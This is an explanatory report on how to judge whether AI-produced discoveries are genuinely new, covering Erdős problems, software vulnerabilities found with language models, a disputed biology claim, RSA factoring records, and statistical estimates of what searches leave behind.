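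Problem 397 is about products of the numbers 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on, where the *m*th number counts the ways to choose *m* things out of 2*m*. Erdős asked in effect whether two different groups of these numbers can have the same product in infinitely many ways. The 3rd, 4th and 50th numbers, for example, have the same product as the 2nd, 6th and 49th, and Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many such pairs of groups. GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same formula, working with Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean. Somebody then noticed that a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad had included an almost identical problem, which one person on a forum discussing the test had called "too easy". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records the match.

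People on social media briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for solving Erdős problem 333. The answer follows directly from a theorem that Erdős had published with Donald Newman in 1977, before he posed the question. Aletheia had already cited that paper, so Google DeepMind's team could correct the mistake quickly.

Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians very rarely duplicate published results like this. They say this is because these solutions are so simple that nobody would have taken much notice if a person had found them. They find it plausible that people had already found all the remaining "new" solutions but never thought them worth publishing. They conclude that the problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty", except possibly problem 1051. Aletheia's solution to that problem does not seem to copy any earlier argument, and mathematicians later worked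 with AI to extend it into a research paper.

### Tao's running record

After the October episode drew attention to the site, Terence Tao started a public page that tracks AI's contributions to Erdős problems. It sorts them by type, so that finding an old paper does not count as solving a problem. According to Scientific American, AI tools soon helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, but mostly by searching the literature. In early February 2026, Feng and colleagues listed only ten problems with new solutions by language models. For one of these, number 281, a solution using a different argument was already in print, so only the proof was new.

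Tao has asked readers to look at the record's caveats before they draw wider conclusions about AI's mathematical ability. In January 2026 he wrote that AI had solved problem 728 "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. He described it as solved "in the spirit of the problem" because the website's users had had to reconstruct what Erdős meant. As far as he knew, the result was not in the literature, but similar results proved by similar methods were. Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain the solution, stresses that it closely follows earlier human arguments. It appears to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

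The page records what people have reported and does not show how many attempts failed. Some problems have several entries, so the July survey had to count problems and entries separately. Bloom has made a stricter estimate. According to Epoch AI, when he chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős in August 2026, he thought AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre.

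### Correct answers to misworded questions

Fifty of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers did not address what Erdős meant, and many of these were trivial. The cause was usually a term with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains which meaning it uses, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations. In other cases, someone had left out a condition when copying the problem, or Erdős himself had stated it badly. Quanta Magazine (2026) credits Bloom with working out the most sensible version of many ambiguous problems, but there are more than a thousand problems, too many for any editor to catch every error.

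A small omission can make the formal version of a true theorem false. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If someone writing the theorem in Lean leaves out the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and a model can "disprove" the theorem in one line. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, because it checks the statement as written.

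The mistake in the wording of Problem 75 was less obvious. The problem concerns networks of points that cannot be coloured with a countable number of colours if joined points must differ in colour. Erdős also meant to limit the number of points, but he left this condition out of a 1995 paper, and Bloom's site reproduced the paper's wording. Aletheia solved the problem as written by applying a theorem from 2020, and the solution was not trivial, so nothing looked wrong. Only specialists whom the team consulted recognised that Erdős had meant to ask a different question.

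An answer to a misworded question may well be new, since nobody had a reason to ask that question before. For the same reason, past attempts at the intended problem are no evidence that the misworded one was hard. It helps to check the wording before the test, as FrontierMath's editors do when they review proposed problems, but Feng and colleagues recommend checking again after a success. A surprisingly short solution to an old problem is a good reason to check whether the question was misworded.

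### Ghostscript: a clue in the program's history

The flaw that Opus 4.6 found in Ghostscript was new in that nobody had reported it, but an earlier security fix had led the model to it. The model worked out what the fix had changed and looked at other places where the program called the same function. It then confirmed the flaw by making a file that crashed the program. Carlini and colleagues report that the maintainers have since fixed it.

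The location of the flaw was therefore new, but whoever wrote the earlier fix already knew that this kind of call could be dangerous. This makes no difference to Ghostscript's users, because an attacker could have learned from the same published fix. It matters a good deal for judging the model, because the find shows that Opus 4.6 can apply a lesson from one part of a program to another, but not that it could have found the flaw without the fix. Its earlier failure with fuzzing and reading the code suggests that this would at least have been harder.

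Whether the training data contained the old fix doesn't matter here, because the model read the fix during the run, as any human reviewer could have done. Many reviewers work this way, including the researchers who search each new set of curl fixes for similar mistakes.

Several of the Erdős solutions are new in the same limited sense. GPT-5.2 Pro's answer to problem 205 resembles a rough argument that van Doorn had already posted in the problem's discussion thread. Aletheia's answer to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. In such cases, as with drug molecules, there is no natural point at which a variation becomes a discovery, so readers need to know what the clue was. Readers can judge the Ghostscript find only because Carlini and colleagues described the clue openly.

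### A finding in somebody's private files

A search of the published record cannot find unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of the model had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They started with more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

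One of these systems occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme sits next to a gene for a partner protein and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats give rise to short RNA molecules when the virus infects bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it edits genes.

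Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the pattern and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* ("A Spanish biologist also suspects that AI has robbed him", 2026) reports that Mestre says he described the system in 2022. He kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account.

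Hunt (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in October, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre told CNN that "it is essentially the same finding", not just work on similar proteins. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he couldn't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggests.

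Anthropic denies that its team learned from Mestre's conversations, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The New York Times reported in September that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment.

If the two findings match, Mestre's came first, whether or not Claude had seen his work. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude rediscovered the pattern without help from Mestre's files, which is nearly as good evidence of ability as a first discovery. The result would be much weaker evidence if any of his analysis had reached the model. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because Mestre's work is unpublished and Anthropic's training data is private.

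Asking specialists before the announcement might have uncovered the earlier work, as it did for some of Aletheia's solutions. Even if Anthropic were clearly first, it would still be uncertain how difficult the find was. *Media Monitor* mentions a biologist's widely shared post, which argued that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

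### How people check

The usual first step is to search the literature, and AI has made this much better. The same kind of model that produces an apparently new proof can often find the earlier paper that shows it isn't new, as Aletheia did with problem 333. But a search works best when the earlier author used similar words for the same question. The Bannais' 1981 remark, for example, did not mention Erdős. A model can also invent references. Aletheia gave false publication details for a result on problem 1105 that is still unpublished.

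Logs of the model's reasoning and web searches help to show whether it looked something up or worked it out. Google DeepMind's team used them to confirm that Aletheia had not opened the earlier solutions it duplicated. The logs can't show what the model absorbed in training. Training can be ruled out as the source only if the earlier work appeared after the training data ended, as van Doorn's comment did.

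Experts can recognise an old idea in new notation, and they know unpublished results that no search would find. But there are few experts on any given problem, and they may disagree. Five mathematicians marked Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051. Four accepted it, one thought a step was too loosely argued, and they still disagreed after debating it. The team published the output of another run instead. Experts are likely to disagree at least as often about whether an argument is really different from an earlier one.

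Software maintainers can tell whether a flaw is new better than anyone else can, because they see private reports. When Anthropic reported a flaw in OpenSSL that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier, no public source would have revealed the duplication before the fix came out. Maintainers can confirm that a flaw is new to them, but they cannot rule out that an attacker has been secretly using it.

Another difficulty is that somebody who has found an unpatched flaw can't publish it without helping attackers, but a claim to have found it is worth little if nobody can check it. Anthropic deals with this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a document. Changing a single letter gives a completely different string, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the string or to write a second document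 that matches it. In April, Carlini and colleagues published a 56-character hash for a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, without naming the program.

The team promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. A flaw still waiting for human review has no deadline yet because it has not been reported.

A hash is better evidence of timing than a company's internal records, which Google DeepMind relies on to date its solution to problem 397. (The team said it was content to give up any claim to have been first.) If Mestre had published hashes of his drafts in 2022, outsiders could now check that he had written them by then. But a hash shows only that a document existed by a certain date. Somebody else may have had the same idea earlier, and outsiders can't check whether the find is correct until the document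 is published.

### In what sense a zero-day find is genuine

Carlini and colleagues wrote that a model's discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine", because the flaw can't have been in the training data. They also ran the model in a container, a closed environment with no internet connection, so it couldn't look up a report as GPT-5 had looked up papers. These conditions come close to ruling out recall of the flaw itself. A flaw known only to criminals or an intelligence agency would still count as new, but the model couldn't have learned about it if nobody had written about it publicly.

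There is a small chance that a flaw unknown to a program's maintainers was in the training data. A user might have described a strange crash on a forum without realising that it was a security flaw, much as the Bannais solved an Erdős problem without realising it. This is much less likely for software than for mathematics, because a flaw usually belongs to particular lines of one program or of programs that copied them, whereas a mathematical fact can follow from a theorem in an apparently unrelated paper. The label "zero-day" is therefore a much better guarantee against memorisation than the label "open" on a list of Erdős problems.

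Even when a flaw was previously unknown, the idea that led to it may not be new. The Ghostscript flaw was a zero-day, but the model got the idea from a public fix. If the training data had included a similar fix from another project, the model could have got the same idea there without leaving any trace in the logs.

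## How much of a find is due to the model rather than money, tools or people?

A model's finds also depend on the people who choose the target, pay for the runs, build the scaffold and, usually, separate the real results from the false ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and presented the model's finds as evidence of a leap in the model's own skill. AISLE replied within days that most of the credit belongs to the system around the model.

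AISLE's system works with any developer's models, so the company gains if customers think the scaffold matters most, while Anthropic gains if they think the model it sells does.

### Small models on isolated code

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes AISLE's first test, which used two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One, in the operating system FreeBSD, is a fairly ordinary memory error in which the program copies data into a space that may be too small for it. The other is the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which takes careful reasoning about arithmetic on very large numbers. AISLE cut out the faulty function, a short piece of code that does one job, and gave it and some background to eight cheap models, most of which anyone can download.

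All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Several of them date from 2025 and the flaw became public in 2026, so they can hardly have memorised it. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, explained it in full. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code secure. Fort calls such abilities "jagged", because a model's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on the next.

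After AISLE published these results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave the corrected FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest of the eight models, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six of the models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the faulty version every time. But on the corrected version, three raised a false alarm in every run, and only GPT-OSS-120b raised none.

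Those three models had described the original overflow correctly, so they had some ability to analyze the code. But they also called the corrected version faulty every time. Nobody could have used their verdicts to tell a faulty function from a sound one, so "eight out of eight" is much weaker than it first appears.

### The same flaws in a whole file

Semgrep, which sells software for scanning code, published its own test on 17 April in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). The company gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, and each had eight attempts per file.

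No attempt produced a complete and correct account of either flaw. In the OpenBSD file, Qwen mentioned the right function in all eight attempts but made it the main finding only once, and Opus 4.6 missed it every time. In the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight attempts, each time after naming a different problem. GPT-5.4 named it as the main finding twice and missed it six times.

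The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. Opus 4.6 and Qwen each explained the OpenBSD flaw fully once and got two of its three elements in most of their other attempts. Gemini still missed the flaw in all eight attempts. On the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained most of the flaw in every attempt.

Semgrep and AISLE disagree partly because they scored answers differently. Semgrep required the exact extent of the overflow for full marks on the FreeBSD flaw, and no model gave it, even when shown the function. AISLE would probably have counted many of those answers as detections. The two companies' results on single functions are therefore closer than they appear from the headlines. They diverge when a model has to find the faulty function itself.

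Semgrep concludes that discovery is "orders of magnitude harder than verification". Its results show that discovery is harder, but eight attempts are too few to measure how much harder. A model with a one-in-four chance of success per attempt would still fail all eight about one time in ten. Neither company ran Mythos Preview on the same material, so the tests don't compare it directly with the ordinary models. Mythos Preview's success rate on the OpenBSD file is also unclear, because Anthropic spread its thousand runs over many files.

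Semgrep also found that models did better when an ordinary program first picked out suspicious code for them. It called this result "not unwelcome", since it sells such programs.

### Why pointing helps so much

Someone who gives a model one faulty function has already ruled out all the others. The part of FreeBSD that AISLE later scanned has about 35,000 files. If a model recognised every real flaw but also raised a false alarm on one sound file in a hundred, it would produce about 350 false alarms. If it raised one on every third file, it would produce more than 11,000. A test that shows the model only faulty code can't detect false alarms, which is why Brower's check was so useful.

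The wording of the question can also narrow the search. In the OpenBSD test, AISLE told the models what kind of arithmetic to consider. Fort lists such hints among the test's limitations and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

But Fort also argues that a good scaffold can direct the model to the relevant code. Anthropic's own scaffold has the model rank a program's files by how likely they are to contain bugs, then starts with the highest-ranked. If software can cheaply cut a large program into small, relevant pieces, recognising a flaw may be most of the remaining work. The argument is reasonable, but nearly all of those pieces will have no flaws, so the system also needs a way to discard false alarms.

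### A cheap scan of a whole operating system

AISLE tried this later in April with a deliberately simple scanner, described in Fort's *System Over Model*. It sends every file to a cheap model, then has a model review each suspected flaw several times. It can search the code for text but can't run it. AISLE first tried the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, before and after the fix. Three models were used in both this trial and the earlier one with the isolated function.

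| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: corrected code cleared | Scanner: flaw found | Scanner: corrected code cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The change in GPT-OSS-20b is the best evidence for AISLE's argument. On its own, the model flagged both the flawed and the corrected code. In the scanner it could tell them apart, with one miss. But Qwen3 did no better in the scanner, and three runs per model is very few. "Cleared" means only that the scanner didn't report this particular flaw in the corrected file. It may have raised false alarms about other things.

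AISLE then scanned all 35,000 files, about 7.5 million lines, in ten hours with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic review. AISLE's staff used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, and a number of these were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error that had apparently been there for 26 years. When AISLE tried six models on the file with that error, each detected it in at least two of three runs, so the find evidently did not depend on one exceptional model.

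Running the models for the weekend cost less than $100, compared with just under $20,000 for Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. But that figure covers only the scans and the trials on known flaws, not the work of sorting the results. AISLE's security experts also wrote knowledge of common C errors into the scanner's instructions, so some of its ability to find flaws came from people.

Fort reports that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found, and expects it to miss many complex logic bugs. Fort also reports that it found the simpler FreeBSD flaw, but does not claim that it found the OpenBSD one.

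AISLE sees further support in its August result on curl, where it found six vulnerabilities after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had found none. Fort quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, as seeing the same pattern there: "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow..." This is impressive testimony about AISLE's system, but it doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because AISLE uses several companies' models, including Anthropic's, and may have spent more on the search.

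### Attempts by outsiders

In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Neither run reported the known flaw. Gemma's output cited a safety check that isn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b detected the flaw, but its own reviews of that finding were inconsistent, so the scanner dropped it.

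The first run alone would have suggested that the models were too weak, but they usually succeeded in repeat runs. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of that file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 further tries.

False alarms were harder to remove. Gemma's first scan reported 30 findings. The researcher checked them all against the code and found one real defect, unrelated to the known flaw. An extra stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, cut the 30 to five. When the researcher gave it the known flaw, the stage kept that too. This shows how much a scaffold can improve without a better model, but the researcher designed the stage after seeing the false alarms, so it still needs testing on other code. clearbluejar also teaches a paid course on building such systems.

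All these runs cost about $12 in model fees, but that excludes the largest expense, which is checking the reports. If a fraction *q* of a system's reports are real, someone has to check 1/*q* reports on average to find each real flaw. If one report in 30 is real and each takes an hour to check, that is 30 hours of expert work per flaw. A model that costs far more to run may be cheaper overall if nearly all its reports are right.

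Niels Provos tried to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw because he had added the faulty code himself in 1998. He described his attempt in August 2026 on the blog of APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. In a scaffold he had built, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw in the old code but couldn't confirm it by running the program. Provos then got Opus 4.6 to confirm it "with some manual steering". Since he already knew where the flaw was and what it looked like, his attempt tested recognition and confirmation more than discovery.

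His later results are better evidence. After he improved the scaffold, it found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used projects that had each been publicly fuzzed for years. One search used GLM 5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and found an 18-year-old flaw. Each search cost between $30 and $150. People still helped confirm some of the flaws and judge how serious they were.

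Provos argues that the ability to find such flaws comes from the scaffold as well as from restricted models like Mythos. Anthropic's results from February also suggest this, since Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 flaws by then. But a smaller model that Provos tried could not run his scaffold at all, and he concludes that the model's quality "sets the floor for what orchestration can extract".

### More flaws, and more money to find them

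If Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, organisations that used it should have found more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) counted high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Flaws often take time to reach the public record, so Epoch expected the counts to grow.

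The increase coincided with the model's release, but also with a surge in spending. Project Glasswing offered participants up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. An organisation that searches its code much harder than before will find more flaws even with an older model.

It is unclear whether spending could explain the whole 3.6-fold rise in finds. In fuzzing, each additional bug takes far more computing than the last, so a rise that large would require an enormous increase in effort. But many of these organisations may hardly have used language models on their code before, and the first searches with any new method tend to find the easiest flaws. A comparison with similar organisations that spent as much on older models would help settle this.

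The participants' own reports don't separate the two causes either. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models, including OpenAI's as well as Mythos, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (staged attacks on its own products) in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch warns that such partners aren't neutral, since Anthropic gave them free credits.

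Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its improvement in finding flaws "on a fixed budget" was less clear. It thought the model was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity more accurately. That would save the expert hours that cheap scanners use up. Epoch also took Mythos's single find in curl as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything else Mythos could find. Later finds in curl seem to weaken that argument.

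### Two factoring records in 16 days

People can solve a famous problem with money, machines and engineering, without any new idea. The clearest example comes from RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products and challenged people to factor them. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the two primes.

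The factoring record had stood since 2020, when a team factored the 250-digit RSA-250. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, announced a factor of the 260-digit RSA-260. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with Claude. Weis (2026) prints both primes in *RSA-896*.

Lu's technical account came out on 9 September, and kjfriedo summarised it in Slovak in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* ("RSA-260 has been factored, and GPUs and AI agents helped set the new record"). Lu used the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size, and an existing open-source program. Devin agents helped to move the heaviest calculations onto GPUs, which AI companies own in large numbers, and to tune the program and organise the work. The whole job took about 4,900 GPU-days,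 which Lu valued at about $414,000. Many GPUs ran in parallel, so the main calculation took only about two weeks.

Weis took a similar route. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, a little over twice as many as Lu's. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) adds that the GPUs were otherwise idle. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) credits the result to coordinating computing capacity rather than to a new algorithm.

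These records have several features one would want from a searched target. The numbers had been public for decades, nobody outside the challenge's creators could have known the answers, and the verification was perfect. But experts already knew how to factor the numbers and roughly what it would cost, and RSA-260 had survived because nobody had spent enough on it. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, estimated that RSA-260 needed about three times as much computing as RSA-250 and called the feat "certainly feasible", according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

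The agents' contribution was still valuable. Lu estimates that the new code cut the practical cost of sieving, the most expensive stage, about tenfold compared with the best publicly known methods. Nobody has measured how much of that saving came from the agents, the GPUs or Lu's own expertise.

Outsiders also couldn't work this out from the result, because the factors would be the same whoever or whatever had found them. Before Lu published the details, Scientific American reported that the feat had seemingly involved no AI, and Lu had claimed, perhaps jokingly, to have used "good old paper and pencil".

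Engineering of this kind soon reaches its limits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), which describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break", estimates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 with the same algorithm. RSA keys in everyday use are typically that size. A model that factored one on ordinary computers would almost certainly have needed a new idea.

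### Separating the causes

The best way to separate the model from the scaffold is to change one at a time. The Java experiment by Fleischer and colleagues came close to this. Moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full scaffold to a much simpler one reduced the number of flaws triggered by 25, while replacing it with the cheaper GPT-5-nano in the full scaffold reduced the number by only 14. The scaffold therefore mattered more in that experiment than the choice between those two models. A similar experiment on the April finds would run Mythos Preview in AISLE's scanner and GPT-5.4-nano in Anthropic's scaffold.

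An equal budget can mean equal runs, equal computing or equal money, and the choice can change which model does better. On Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the closest thing Epoch could find to a benchmark for discovering flaws, Mythos Preview crashed 76.7 percent of the entry points in one run each and Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5 percent. If two Opus runs cost no more than one Mythos run and were independent of each other, both would fail on about 15 percent of entry points (0.385 × 0.385), so Opus would crash about 85 percent and beat Mythos on the same budget. Its real score would be lower, because some entry points are harder than others and the second run would often fail where the first did. Nobody can say which model finds more per dollar without repeated runs. In mathematics, FrontierMath Erdős handles this by giving every model a budget of $300 per problem.

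Testers can also try older models on the same target. If the previous model finds the same flaw with the same scaffold and number of runs, the new model wasn't essential. Older models are well suited to this test because their training ended before anyone published the flaw. Epoch made this kind of comparison after GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem.

Anthropic has acknowledged that hunts for new flaws are a poor way to measure a model precisely. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call them qualitative evaluations, useful for showing what a model can do. They wanted repeatable, quantitative tests, but in April the public ones were too easy for Mythos Preview. So in May they reported results on two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and on an updated version of SCONE-bench, which Anthropic had developed with the research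 programme MATS.

These benchmarks test how well models exploit flaws, most of which have already been identified for them, so they can't replace searches of software that others have combed. But they show how to control a comparison between models. ExploitBench gives every model the same scaffold and a limit of 300 turns. ExploitGym gives every model the same instructions and two hours, but uses the scaffold each model's developer recommends, so its scores reflect the scaffold as well as the model.

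Repeatable tests reuse known flaws, which brings back the risk of contamination. For the updated SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues therefore used only the 12 cases reported after the training data of every model in the comparison had ended.

It is just as important to record the searches that found nothing and the times a person stepped in. For instance, outsiders know only from Alpöge's own account that he guided the early work on the Riemann hypothesis. Provos reported his own steering and the smaller model's failure, so readers can see that his scaffold needed a capable model and, at first, a knowledgeable person.

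## How can one estimate what an earlier search left behind, and how many targets a test needs?

People who look for sunken aircraft, count insects in a forest or screen soil for antibiotics have had to estimate for decades how much a search left behind. They have published formulas for how far an empty search should lower that estimate. Each formula relies on assumptions about the search, and when those assumptions fail, it usually underestimates what is left.

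### When a search comes back empty

Suppose that a find exists in some place with probability *p*, and that a search there would detect it with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the find is there anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The chance that a find remains after an empty search is the chance that it exists and the search missed it, divided by the chance that the search finds nothing for any reason. If the chance was 50 percent at the start, an empty search with a 90 percent detection rate lowers it to about 9 percent (0.05/0.55). With a 20 percent detection rate, the chance is still 44 percent (0.4/0.9), only slightly below the original 50 percent.

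Bernard Koopman published the mathematics of search in the 1950s, and Lawrence Stone later developed it. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in which the value of *d* mattered a great deal. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. By mid-2010, ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons and two sonar searches of the seabed had failed to find it. French investigators then asked Stone's team for a map of where the wreck might be. The team spread 75,000 points over the possible area and updated each point's probability according to who had searched there and how well.

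The team estimated a 90 percent chance of hearing a working beacon from within 1,730 metres and an 80 percent chance that a beacon survives a crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, a passing ship would have had a 92 percent chance of detecting at least one. If they always survived or failed together, the chance was 72 percent. The team thought the second case was more likely and used a weighted average of 77 percent.

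The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered. Investigators later connected one of the beacons to a fully charged battery, and it produced no signal. Stone's team had doubted the beacons beforehand and drawn a second map, assuming both had failed. The wreck was in a high-probability part of that map, and the 2011 search found it within a week.

A. H. Welsh pointed out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that searchers would have missed the wreck if they had ruled out the area that ships had already covered. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) says that the ships would very probably have heard the beacons if they were working. The detection rate was therefore reasonable if the beacons worked and zero if they didn't, and the average of 0.77 hid this difference. The response recommends carrying both possibilities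 through the calculation.

Anthropic can measure *d* for its own software test. Mythos Preview caused a crash at 76.7 percent of the OSS-Fuzz entry points with a known crash, and at roughly 600 of all 7,000 entry points. If it detects crashes equally well everywhere, about 780 entry points have one (600/0.767), including some 180 of the 6,400 where it found nothing. The real number is probably higher, because known crashes are likely to be easier to find than unknown ones.

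### Searching again in the same way

Stone and colleagues also had to account for the first six days after the crash, when aircraft and ships saw no debris. A competent search should have found some, so the team assumed a 70 percent chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. One can use the same approach to estimate how much repeating a search helps when the method may have a blind spot.

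Suppose a flaw has a 50 percent chance of existing. If it exists, there is a 50 percent chance that the search method cannot detect it at all; otherwise, each pass detects it 90 percent of the time. A single pass would then detect an existing flaw 45 percent of the time. The table compares repeated passes with this method to passes that have the same 45 percent detection rate but fail independently of one another, as they might if each used a different method.

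| Empty passes | Chance the flaw is there, same blind spot | Chance the flaw is there, independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 34% | 23% |
| 10 | 33% | 0.3% |

If every pass has the same blind spot, the chance never falls below a third, however many passes the searcher makes. The first pass rules out nearly everything that the method can rule out. Fuzzing through the same harnesses for years repeats a search in this way.

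Language models vary more between runs than a fixed program does, but their runs are far from independent. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, ran each scan five times with several model setups. Of the 158 known flaws that a setup found at least once, it found 134 (85 percent) in all five scans. A sixth scan would therefore mostly find the same flaws again, and five empty scans by one model are much weaker evidence that no flaws remain than five empty scans by unrelated methods.

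### Counting what turned up only once

Often nobody can measure *d*, but a record of rare events still offers information about events nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimator, which came out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, estimates the chance that the next observation will show something new as *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of things that appeared exactly once and *n* is the number of observations.

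We can see why by comparing each observation with all the others. An observation adds something new only if it is the single sighting of that thing. The share of such observations is *f*₁/*n*, so one more observation should add something new about as often.

Böhme (2018) applied this to fuzzing in *STADS*. A fuzzer generates inputs and records which path each one takes through the program. Böhme treats each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught, and its path as the animal's species. In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images.

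| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The Good–Turing estimate was a better guide to how close the fuzzer was to finishing than the time since the last new path, which would have misled a tester who relied on it alone. The last new path was 18 minutes old at 12 hours, which suggests that the fuzzer was nearly finished, but only 31 seconds old at 24 hours. The Good–Turing estimate showed the opposite trend, and the following six days confirmed it by bringing only about 300 more paths.

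The last row of the table uses a related formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which estimates the number of unseen species as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If many species have been seen once and few have been seen twice, many more probably remain unseen. At 12 hours the formula gives 447²/140, or about 1,430 paths beyond the 4,944 already found.

These estimates are rough. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths and the 24-hour figures about 5,200, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. The formulas assume that every observation is a random draw from the same population, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer changes what it tries based on earlier results. In the same campaign, the share of the program's statements that the fuzzer had executed jumped from 70.5 to 83.3 percent between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, while Böhme's extrapolation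 had predicted 71.7 percent. Most of the other predictions were within a percentage point, and the estimators also did reasonably well in a trial on six programs.

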